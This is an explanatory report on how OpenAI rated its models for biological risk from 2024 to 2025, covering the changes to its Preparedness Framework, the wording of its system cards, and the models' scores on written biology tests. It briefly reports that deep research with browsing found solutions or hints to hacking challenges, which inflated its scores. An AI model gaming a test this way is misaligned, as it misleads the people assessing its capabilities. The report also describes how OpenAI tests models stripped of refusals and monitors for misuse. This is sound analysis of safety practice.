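# OpenAI's biology ratings from Medium to High, 2024 to 2025

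## How OpenAI rated models for biological risk

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It lists the kinds of catastrophe that the company's AI models might help cause, defines levels of dangerous capability for each, and commits the company to safeguards that depend on the level a model reaches. Biological weapons have been on the list from the start. A model that can explain laboratory work and find out why an experiment failed is useful to students and drug companies, but the same ability might help someone make a dangerous pathogen that they could not have made alone.

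OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium for biological risk in September 2024. In July 2025 it began applying the safeguards for the next level, High, to its products. Between those dates it rewrote the policy that defines the levels, changing the definition of High and removing the definition of Medium.

### Four levels: the version of December 2023

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy (how far a model can act and sustain itself without people) and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). OpenAI was to rate every model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. Biological risk was included in the CBRN rating and had no separate rating.

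In the CBRN category, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave experts "meaningfully improved assistance" that made them better able to create a known threat. The help OpenAI had in mind included tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. OpenAI judged the added risk to be limited because these experts already had considerable expertise and a reputation in their field.

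A model could reach High by giving anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create a CBRN threat, or by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat. OpenAI reasoned that helping people with basic training would greatly increase the number of possible attackers, especially for biological and chemical weapons, which have lighter material requirements. It considered even a weak novel threat important as a leading indicator of catastrophic new ones, against which vaccines and other defences would be much weaker or would not exist.

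OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called the CBRN levels "a bit of a mess" and had trouble telling High from Critical, the top level. One way for a model to reach Critical was to let anyone create a known threat, while High assumed the user had basic training. But thezvi argued that with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, a few billion people could probably get through an introductory course in six months, so the two descriptions cover nearly the same people.

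Every model was to get two scores, one before safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and one after ("post-mitigation"). OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored High or below after safeguards. A model that scored High before safeguards could therefore still be released if the safeguards lowered its score to Medium. OpenAI thought that restricting release to trusted parties was one safeguard that might achieve this. By the time a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI also had to have strengthened its security against theft of the model.

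Hardening of that kind takes time, so OpenAI also promised to forecast risks to "develop lead times on safety and security measures". The Preparedness team, which ran the tests, was to send a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. When needed, the team was also to summarize the evidence for an "early warning". In OpenAI's hypothetical example, the team finds a much better way of prompting a model and predicts that the cybersecurity risk will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training, so the company has those months to prepare.

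All these warnings were for people inside OpenAI, and the company did not promise in version 1 to publish any of them. Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's lead time, so they have to use a cruder measure called notice, which is the time between a public warning that a level was near and the day OpenAI gave a model that level. Notice can be shorter than lead time if OpenAI saw a level coming and waited to say so publicly. OpenAI never set a minimum notice.

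### Two levels: the version of April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced this policy with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI kept the High and Critical levels and removed Low and Medium, which it described as "not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is fair as far as release goes, because OpenAI could release a model rated at either of the lower levels, and a move from Low to Medium didn't change what it had to do. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed but regretted the loss, since the four levels had made it possible to place a model on a scale and to ask how dangerous Medium was and what might change that.

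OpenAI also narrowed the category to Biological and Chemical, moving nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for further research. It prioritizes biology tests because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category.

| Level | Version 1, December 2023 (CBRN) | Version 2, April 2025 (biological and chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
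| Medium | Helps existing experts to create a known threat | No such level |
| High | Helps anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel threat | Helps novices to create a known threat, compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or helps anyone at all to create a known threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis cycle without people when connected to equipment | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the full cycle without people when connected to equipment |

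High now requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Counterfactual assistance is how much more a novice can do with the model than without it. OpenAI's baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Had OpenAI compared each model with whatever was on the internet at the time, the baseline would have included earlier chatbots, and the difference could have stayed small for years while the total help kept growing.

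A competitor's model does not change that baseline either. If another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own, on conditions that include acknowledging this publicly and staying more protective than the other company, but the definition of High stays the same.

Under version 2, helping an expert develop a novel threat no longer makes a model High. It makes the model Critical if the threat is highly dangerous, and otherwise crosses no threshold. A model that helps experts develop milder novel threats but does little for novices therefore counts as neither High nor Critical. The size of this gap depends on how much more capable a model must be to help with the highly dangerous threats. In 2023 thezvi guessed that a model able to help a dedicated expert with one kind could also help with the other, in which case there is no gap. OpenAI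 reasoned in version 1 that help with the milder threats would come first and give warning of the worse ones. If that was right, OpenAI has given up an early warning. OpenAI lists twelve changes in the log at the back of version 2, but omits this one and the 2021 baseline. thezvi warned readers not to rely on the log, though the same post judged the new biological definitions clearer and stronger than the old.

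The release rule changed as well. Under version 1, OpenAI was to run the same tests again on the safeguarded model and look for a Medium score. It now calls that approach flawed. A High model stays High, and OpenAI may release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For biology, the safeguards are security controls against theft and, before any outside release, protections against misuse such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access. thezvi called the change a "rather large retreat on the commitments" but also said it was not a functional change, because safeguards had always been the answer to a High model. Both remarks seem right, since OpenAI treats a High model much as before but no longer has to show a lower score afterwards.

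### From test scores to a rating

Under version 2, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every frontier model it plans to release. The biology tests cover five stages of creating a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a given level. Staff put the results, and anything that affects how far to trust them, in a Capabilities Report that goes to SAG.

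SAG can then find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive. A deep dive is slower and more expensive, and can involve experts probing the model, outside evaluators, or studies in which people do real laboratory experiments. Studies with human participants had a more central place in Version 1, at least on paper. Its sample scorecard, which OpenAI filled with made-up entries, listed trials in which people wrote plans for a dangerous biological agent using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. One trial used trained biologists and another used undergraduates with some biology coursework. These groups match the people in the definitions of Medium and High almost exactly.

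SAG weighs the "totality of available evidence", including doubts about the tests themselves, so no single score settles the rating. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, SAG may conclude that it is not High, but passing them shows only that it may be. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European law, says explicitly that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Version 2 neither describes the biology tests in detail nor gives their threshold scores, as the newsletter ailabwatch noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Those are in the system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models and products.

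A model can therefore end up in between, with scores too good to rule out High but no proof that a novice could succeed with its help. Version 2 has no name for this state, but it commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. In July 2025 the company went further and chose to treat ChatGPT agent as High, applying the safeguards of a High model as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that there was no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI has since applied the same reasoning to cyber capabilities, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a coming model.

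SAG makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the decisions. Leadership also appoints SAG's members and chair, and may act without consulting the group. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. This arrangement is nearly the same in both versions, and thezvi objected in 2023 that the group could advise against a release but not stop one. The published ratings are OpenAI's own judgements of its models, though the company says it will bring in outside evaluators when a release warrants deeper testing and they are available.

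### Why the tests use a model that does not refuse

OpenAI tests a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse, instead of the model that customers use. The customer model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal scores no points, so a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. Anyone who found a way past the refusals would still get the knowledge. OpenAI's earlier system cards use "pre-mitigation" for a similar test version. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks for tests with a negligible rate of refusals, the most capable settings, and the best available scaffolding, meaning the prompts and tools around a model that help it do more.

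In version 1, OpenAI promised to test models without safeguards, after fine-tuning them (giving them extra training) for the particular misuse. Version 2 is less demanding in this respect because the testing effort depends on what access outsiders will have. OpenAI gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it intends to release. For a model that people can reach only through OpenAI's servers, removing its refusals before testing may be enough.

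OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, and these let the model do more than it did in testing. Version 1 gives a hypothetical example in which a new prompting technique suddenly brings a higher level within reach. The lower bound applies only to what testers managed to get out of the model. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies, and a high score on one does not set a lower bound on how much a novice would gain at a laboratory bench.

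### Ratings before and after the rewrite

In OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from early 2025, SAG recommended Medium for the pre-mitigation model, both overall and for CBRN. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the first under version 2, reports only that the two models "do not reach the High threshold". OpenAI never rated o3 Medium. "Not High" covers everything from a model no better than a search engine to one just short of the High threshold, so a series of "not High" ratings cannot show whether models are getting closer to it. The lowest of the three CBRN tiers in the 2026 governance document is as broad, covering both minimal advantage over public information and minor help to experts.

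The criteria for High also changed between versions. When OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices, version 1 was in force, and a model could still reach High by helping experts. By July, when OpenAI first treated a product as High, only help to novices counted, and it was measured against the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline probably makes High easier to reach, while dropping the expert criterion makes it harder, so neither version is simply stricter. The two versions have similar wording for people with basic training. Both the February warning and the July decision concerned such people, so it is worth measuring how much notice the warning gave.

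Forecasting has a smaller role in Version 2. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), published that February, still described the work of the Preparedness team as "identifying, forecasting and quantifying" dangerous capabilities. Version 2 has no monthly report and no passage on early warnings, though SAG may recommend investments that OpenAI forecasts it will need for upcoming models. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and reasoning with each major release, but it can choose whether to warn about the next model. The rules may change again, as OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

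## What OpenAI's documents said from August 2024 to June 2025

In its system cards, OpenAI opens each risk category with a short summary explaining the rating. It published seven of these cards between August 2024 and April 2025, and in June 2025 a blog post about models it had not yet released. The ratings changed little. OpenAI rated biological risk Low once and Medium five times, then found two models to be below High under the new version of its framework. It changed the summaries much more, mostly in what it wrote about novices.

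### From Low to Medium

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024, after it had released the text version of GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model that summer. The card covers the biology rating in one sentence, which rates GPT-4o Low because it did not advance the creation of biological threats enough to meet the Medium threshold. OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and a study in which experts and novices answered written questions with the help of either the internet or GPT-4o.

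GPT-4o was nevertheless rated Medium overall, because OpenAI uses a model's highest category rating as its overall rating and GPT-4o had just crossed into Medium for persuasion. The next model was also rated Medium overall, so anyone who followed only the overall rating would have missed the increase in the biology rating.

That step came on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, SAG rated both models Medium for CBRN. Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* quoted the key finding that the models "can help experts with the operational planning" of reproducing a known biological threat. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* reported that OpenAI went no higher because such experts already know a great deal and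 non-experts could not use the models to create a threat.

OpenAI does not define "operational planning" in these summaries. Its later system card for o3 uses the phrase for steps covered in written questions about creating a biological threat, so OpenAI meant written help.

SAG gave o1-preview the same biology rating before and after safeguards, "to err on the side of caution", and did so again for o1 and o3-mini. The safeguarded models refused many of the dangerous questions, but SAG did not lower their ratings for this. These three cards therefore don't show how OpenAI would have applied version 1's release rule to a model that really was High.

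OpenAI responded to the Medium rating, though it had no obligation to. In its December 2024 system card for o1, it reported closer monitoring for CBRN and persuasion, "given their Medium designation", and said it was also filtering out training data that could help CBRN weapons spread.

### Why OpenAI thought non-experts could not do it

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) kept o1-preview's Medium rating, which was based on chemistry and biology. OpenAI rated o1 Low for radiological and nuclear weapons, but noted that it could not test some steps because it had used no classified information.

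The biology summary repeated the finding about experts, and OpenAI again considered the risk limited because experts already have so much expertise. The models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, OpenAI wrote, because creating them "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

The argument is that the same model can help an expert and do next to nothing for a novice. Someone who has only read about laboratory work may know what should happen in an experiment but be unable to carry it out, because the skill comes with practice. If practice is what the novice lacks, better text from a chatbot will not help them much. An expert already has the practice and can make use of better plans.

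This is plausible, but OpenAI had not tested it. The o1 card lists ten kinds of chemical and biological evaluation, and all the people who took part were specialists rather than novices. The study for GPT-4o had included novices, but they answered written questions, which could not show whether they would succeed in a laboratory. The post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* also questioned OpenAI's evidence for concluding that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices with laboratory skills, since OpenAI was still developing a hands-on test of this when it released the model.

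The card also contains some evidence against the claim. One test used questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and OpenAI chose troubleshooting questions whose answers are known only to people who have tried the protocol. OpenAI evidently thought that part of what practice teaches can be put into words, and o1 did better on this test than the median expert. "Cannot replace" is too strong if a model can supply some of that knowledge. But picking the right explanation of a failed experiment from a list is much easier than noticing and fixing a failure in one's own work. OpenAI may well have been right about o1, but it wrote as if the matter were settled.

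OpenAI was more careful about the future, writing that help to experts "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". The idea seems to be that models will help experts before they help people with less training, so a Medium finding is an early sign of High. OpenAI did not say how early. The finding was the same in September, December and January, so it could not show whether the models were getting closer to High over those months.

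On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a fast model that was particularly good at coding, and again gave a rating of Medium. OpenAI reused the December summary almost unchanged, including the sentence about non-experts, but added the word "yet" when it said that creating a threat required laboratory skills that the models "cannot yet replace". An editor might have added the word for accuracy, so it is weak evidence on its own. But in December OpenAI had described the barrier as if it were fixed, and now it allowed that a model might get past it.

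### "On the cusp": February 2025

OpenAI dropped the sentence altogether less than four weeks later. On 25 February it published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds. The card has a Medium rating in all four categories. Its biology summary starts with the usual finding about experts, but the rest of the summary is new.

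OpenAI wrote that, judging by several of its biology evaluations, its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with making known biological threats. A model that gave such help would reach the High level. It expected capability to keep growing rapidly and models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It was spending more on safeguards and on harder, more realistic evaluations. It also encouraged others to prepare for a world in which lack of information was much less of an obstacle, for example by improving the physical security of materials that could contribute to a biological threat.

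This does not strictly contradict the January card, because a model on the cusp of helping novices does not help them yet. But OpenAI's argument had changed. In December and January it had cited a bottleneck, hands-on laboratory skill, that no score on a written test could remove. In February it cited the evaluations and the trend, and the summary does not mention hands-on skills. If the bottleneck was real in January, OpenAI should have explained why it mattered less in February. Most of the biology tests in the card are about troubleshooting or tacit knowledge, so OpenAI may have come to think that good troubleshooting advice makes up for some lack of practice, but the summary does not discuss this.

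OpenAI does not name the evaluations behind the warning or give dates for "the near future". It writes of "our models" in general, so the warning covers more than deep research. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that when a score meets an indicator or appears close to meeting one, SAG analyses the data further before deciding whether the model has reached the level. "On the cusp" fits a model that is getting close. The warning was voluntary, since version 1 provided only for internal warnings.

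OpenAI opened deep research to subscribers on its Pro plan on 2 February 2025, about three weeks before it made its test results public in the system card. The launch date is not in the card, but OpenAI writes there that it ran its Preparedness evaluations before making deep research available to Pro users, and did more testing of selected risks before widening the release.

OpenAI published the January card two days before the Pro launch, when it had probably already run at least some of the evaluations behind the February warning. The card's statement that the models could not yet replace laboratory skills was about o3-mini, and may have been true of it. But someone who read it on 31 January could not have known that OpenAI was about to launch a model it would soon describe so differently.

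### GPT-4.5, two days later

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February and rated it Medium for CBRN. The rating appears in both the PDF of the card and the scorecard on OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* web page. In the biology section, OpenAI (2025) went back to the older wording: the model can help experts with operational planning, the risk is limited because they are experts, and the finding may be a leading indicator. It left out the sentence about non-experts from January and the warning from two days before.

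OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for leaving the warning out of the GPT-4.5 card, since repeating it would have suggested that this model was close to High as well. GPT-4.5 was very large, but it was not one of the reasoning models that had driven the recent gains. OpenAI wrote in the launch-day version of the card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the Preparedness evaluations.

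OpenAI published the deep research and GPT-4.5 cards in the same week and rated both models Medium, although it thought that GPT-4.5 added nothing new and that deep research showed its models were on the verge of High. By then, Medium had covered models that OpenAI said did not enable non-experts, a model on the cusp of helping novices, and a model for which OpenAI made no statement about novices. Readers had to consult the summaries to learn how close High was.

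### April 2025: the same warning again

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the day after it replaced the framework. SAG found that neither model reached High in any category. The new framework had no Medium level, but OpenAI kept the old Medium finding in the biology summary, including the remarks about limited risk and a leading indicator, and added the February warning after it.

OpenAI repeated all five sentences of the February warning in the April card, in the same order. The only difference is that the first now begins "As we wrote in our deep research system card". OpenAI kept the phrase "high risk threshold", although version 2 defines High as a level of capability and the card elsewhere uses the new term, "High capability threshold". OpenAI had drafted the paragraph under the old definition of High, but the sentence about novices still made sense under the new one because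 both definitions counted help to novices.

The April warning was not independent of the February one. Deep research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for web browsing, so both cards describe the same model family at different stages of development. OpenAI also opened the April paragraph in a way that presented it as a repetition of its earlier view. It reran the biology evaluations on o3 and o4-mini, but it did not use the results to make its forecast more precise or to say that High was any closer.

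According to the April card, OpenAI had finished o3 since February, with its full set of tools, but SAG still judged it to be below High. Under the new framework, a model that reaches High needs a Safeguards Report, a document setting out its protections. OpenAI did not need one for o3 or o4-mini, but it reported that it had put "significant mitigations" in place for these models.

### June 2025: "upcoming" models

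OpenAI's wording became firmer on 18 June 2025, when it wrote in the blog post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology under its framework. In February and April, it had said that its models were near the High threshold and that it expected them to cross it soon. In June, OpenAI still gave no date, and it confirmed that o3 remained below the threshold.

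A footnote in the post defines High as meaningful help to "novice actors with basic relevant training", which matches version 2 of the framework. The body of the post covers a wider range of risks, including people with minimal expertise recreating known threats and highly skilled people getting help with bioweapons, though under version 2 a model is no longer rated High for helping experts.

OpenAI published no new test results to support the change and referred readers to its system cards. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict real misuse. It was still investing in studies that would measure how well novices perform harmless stand-in tasks in a laboratory. It justified acting anyway by the size of the possible harm, and it rejected waiting for a biological attack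 before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It used the same reasoning a month later when it decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High, a decision that Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported on 22 July.

By June, OpenAI no longer treated the physical side of the work as a reason for reassurance, as it had in December. Its June post said that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, but that such barriers "are not absolute". The obstacle in the o1 card was the skill to do laboratory work, which a person with access to a laboratory may still lack.

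Most of the post is about safeguards. OpenAI planned to train its models to give the general public high-level explanations of topics such as virology and genetic engineering, but to hold back step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting. Monitors on all products with frontier models were to block suspicious answers and send cases to human reviewers where needed. OpenAI could then suspend accounts and, in egregious cases, notify the police. It paired biologists with people skilled at breaking AI systems to attack these defences, because few people are good at both. It also described its protections against theft of model weights and its plans to give vetted institutions fuller access.

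OpenAI had already put early versions of these measures on o3 and other models that it rated below High. It had used them to improve the monitoring and to "work out the kinks" in its human review. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach. OpenAI also announced a July meeting on biological defence with government researchers and non-governmental organisations.

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), which appeared the same day, quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High. He was more specific than the post in naming the line of models, but more cautious in including only some of them. He gave no exact timeframe either.

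Heidecke also said that OpenAI was not yet worried about completely new biological threats and was more concerned about people replicating things that experts already know well. The latter concern matches the High threshold of version 2. Axios explained "novice uplift" as help for people without a background in biology. OpenAI's definition assumes some basic relevant training, so its novices are a smaller and more capable group than Axios's readers might have thought.

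Heidecke said OpenAI's safeguards needed to detect harmful use almost perfectly. A system that performed at 99%, or even one that failed only once in 100,000 cases, would not be good enough. Human monitors would have to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed. This standard is hard to meet, and OpenAI had just told the public that it expected to need it soon.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, talked to Axios about working more with the US government and national laboratories, and about using AI against people who try to misuse it. He also argued that more powerful models made it important for the United States to lead the worldwide build-out of AI infrastructure. Lehane was thus making the company's case on industrial policy alongside its warning about biology. This doesn't make the warning false, and other companies were reaching similar conclusions. Axios noted that Anthropic,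 a rival developer, had announced new precautions when it released Claude 4 a month earlier, because of the risk that the model might help with biological and nuclear threats.

### The statements in order

| Date | Model | Biology rating | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | Does not advance threat creation enough for Medium |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Medium (CBRN) | Can help experts plan a known threat; non-experts cannot use the models to create one |
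| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Medium | As for o1-preview; novices lack laboratory skills that models "cannot replace"; possible "leading indicator" |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | As for o1, but skills that models "cannot yet replace" |
| 25 February 2025 | Deep research (early o3) | Medium | Can help experts; models "on the cusp" of helping novices; High expected "in the near future" |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Medium | Can help experts; possible "leading indicator"; no statement on novices |
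| 16 April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Not High | Can help experts; February's warning repeated |
| 18 June 2025 | Upcoming models | None yet | Expected to reach High; o3 still below it |

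## Scores on written biology tests

OpenAI did not name the biology evaluations behind its February 2025 warning, but most of the biology evaluations in its system cards are written tests. A model answers questions about laboratory work or creating a biological threat, and OpenAI compares its score with that of human specialists. Four of these tests recur across the cards, and OpenAI added a fifth when it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

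The models' scores mostly rose over the year, but they correspond poorly to the ratings. GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low for biology, had already beaten several of the human scores. The models that OpenAI treated as High in July and August 2025 did not clearly beat any human score that o3 had failed to beat.

### What the tests ask and how models scored

The long-form questions ask for written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI designed them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. A version of o1-preview without safeguards marks the answers against a detailed rubric, and OpenAI compared its marks with a biosecurity expert's. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview and o1-mini did well on the last four stages, often much better than GPT-4o, but poorly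 on the first.

In January 2025, o3-mini either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or exceeded 20% on each of those four stages. Deep research was the first model to exceed 20% on all five, and o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent later did too. OpenAI does not explain the 20% mark, and these cards contain no human score for the test. Refusals also affect scores more on this test than on the others. According to OpenAI, the released version of deep research refused reliably and scored 0% on the four later stages.

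The virology test has 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Each question combines text and images, and the model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. OpenAI gives the average human score as 40% but doesn't say who those people were. In December 2024 OpenAI reported 59% for o1, 18 points more than GPT-4o. o3-mini then scored 53%. Deep research with browsing scored 62% without safeguards and 55% with them. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models.

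For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI switched, on SecureBio's advice, to a harder version of the test in which a model may have to select several answers. The median specialist scores 22.1% on this version, and every model in the comparison scored higher. The August scores are on a different scale from February's 62%, so the two are not directly comparable.

ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory. Each of its 108 questions takes a common published protocol (the written instructions for an experiment), introduces a serious error, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the protocol. OpenAI first used the multiple-choice version. In December 2024 it removed the answer options, so models had to write short answers, and gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

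The median scientist scored 42%. OpenAI also gives a consensus score but does not define it. It is probably the score the experts would get by pooling their answers. OpenAI reported it as 57% in December and 54% in every later card, without explaining the change.

The models scored well below scientists on this open-ended version. o1 beat GPT-4o by six to eight points but stayed below the median scientist's 42%. In January, OpenAI reported 23% for o3-mini with safeguards and 18% without them, so the version it uses to measure full capability does not always score higher. Deep research with safeguards got 28% with browsing and 27% without. The only score above 42% came in April, from a version of o3, and OpenAI later lowered it.

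Until February OpenAI also ran BioLP-Bench, a published test of the same kind with 800 questions from 11 protocols. The average expert scores 38.4%. o1-preview got 36%, o3-mini reached the expert score in January, and deep research exceeded it. OpenAI left this test out of its system cards from April on.

The tacit knowledge test is closest to OpenAI's argument about laboratory skill. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions on the same five stages, focusing on points where a lack of practical know-how would be an obstacle. In September 2024, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and a near-final o1-preview scored 69.1%, but OpenAI gave no human score. In December it added two human scores, 57% for the median expert and 80% for the expert consensus.

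In January 2025, OpenAI began comparing models with the 80th-percentile expert instead of the median. That expert scored 63%, higher than about four-fifths of the PhD scientists tested. The version of o3-mini without safeguards scored 68%. Deep research scored 68% and 72%, and the difference seems to come from browsing. No model has beaten the experts' consensus score. In August, o3 still had the highest score of any model, ahead of GPT-5.

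OpenAI built the fifth test, TroubleshootingBench, itself. It asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write down protocols they had used in the laboratory. Any protocol adapted from a publication had to differ from it in at least several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions about each protocol, each describing a realistic mistake in carrying it out and the resulting failure. After review by other experts, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions. Twelve more PhD scientists took it, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

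OpenAI calls this figure an indicative threshold but doesn't use that term for the human scores on the other four tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether beating the median expert on ProtocolQA, for example, would meet a condition for High or only serve as a comparison.

### Which model first beat each human score

Many of the human scores became available after the model scores, so the comparisons in the table below are partly retrospective. The table includes Cloning Scenarios, a FutureHouse test of planning DNA work, which OpenAI used in September 2024, and the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. The human scores for both tests come from FutureHouse, whose experts could use the internet and, for the cloning questions, specialist software.

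| Test | Human score | First OpenAI model to beat it | Its biology rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Average human, 40% | GPT-4o | Low |
| Tacit knowledge | Median expert, 57% | GPT-4o | Low |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert, 63% | GPT-4o | Low |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Experts with internet, about 79% | o1-preview | Medium |
| BioLP-Bench | Average expert, 38.4% | o3-mini | Medium |
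| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Median expert, 42% | o3, until OpenAI lowered its score | Not High |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Consensus, 54% | None | |
| Tacit knowledge | Consensus, 80% | None | |
| Cloning Scenarios | Experts with software, 60% | None | |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% | Not stated | |

The table leaves out the harder virology questions, because every model in the August comparison beat the specialists' 22.1% at once.

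GPT-4o's three entries are a little less solid than they look. It beat the average human in virology by only about one point. Its tacit knowledge score of 66.7% is from September 2024, when OpenAI combined 32 attempts at each question into one answer, which tends to raise a score. Still, OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that every model except the safeguarded o3-mini had beaten the 80th-percentile expert. A model rated Low had therefore probably outscored a very good PhD scientist on questions that OpenAI chose because they are hard to answer without practice.

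Hardly anyone thought GPT-4o could help someone make a weapon, so I think the evidence suggests that these questions measure something well short of that ability. A less convincing reading is that the rating was too low.

The February warning did not follow a new win over humans either. Deep research beat the same human scores as o3-mini and missed the same ones. It improved on the best earlier results by only three points in virology, four in tacit knowledge and about five on ProtocolQA. The only mark it was the first to pass was the unexplained 20% on the idea stage of the long-form questions. OpenAI may have been looking at the trend, or at evidence from experts who probed the model, but there was no jump in the written scores to match the change in OpenAI's wording.

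Comparing o3 with the models that OpenAI treated as High gives the same result. ChatGPT agent had the best score on open-ended ProtocolQA, but OpenAI reported that it was below the median expert. On virology it did not improve on its predecessors. On tacit knowledge, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 both scored between the 80th-percentile expert and the consensus, as o3 had. On the long-form questions, GPT-5 seemed able to bring together the relevant information at every stage, and the other models all exceeded 20%.

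TroubleshootingBench may be an exception. GPT-5 had the top score, one percentage point above o3, a difference of one or two questions out of 156. OpenAI does not state in words whether either model beat the 36.4% threshold. If the threshold fell between their scores, only GPT-5 passed it.

### How OpenAI lowered o3's score

On 16 April 2025, OpenAI reported that all but one of the o3 and o4-mini models it tested on open-ended ProtocolQA did worse than the median expert. The exception, a helpful-only version of o3 with web access, scored 43%, one percentage point above the median. No OpenAI model had beaten the median expert on this test before.

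Three months later, in the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI cited the 43% and wrote that the same model's plotted score was now lower "as a result of further decontamination efforts". All models, including ChatGPT agent, now scored below both the median and the consensus.

Contamination inflates a model's score when the model has seen or looked up the answers. Developers used to guard against it by keeping test questions out of the training data. In February 2025 OpenAI explained that this is no longer enough for a model that can search the web, because the model may find a marking scheme, a published solution, or even a discussion of the test that contains a hint. OpenAI's clearest example comes from hacking challenges. Deep research with browsing solved 56.8% of the university-level ones per attempt. When OpenAI excluded the attempts in which the model had found solutions or hints,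 the figure was 39%, about the same as without browsing.

Browsing can also raise scores without contamination. The virology questions were not online, but browsing still raised the score on them because the model found useful background information. A person using the model would have that information too, so a test that removed it would understate what the model can do. On the tacit knowledge questions, which are also unpublished, browsing added seven points for the released o3 and nothing for o4-mini.

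ProtocolQA is in between. FutureHouse had published the original questions, and OpenAI changed only the format. In February OpenAI argued that contamination had little effect, because deep research scored only one point higher with browsing than without. This was a reasonable inference about deep research, but it did not hold for o3. In April OpenAI warned that online discussions still posed a risk.

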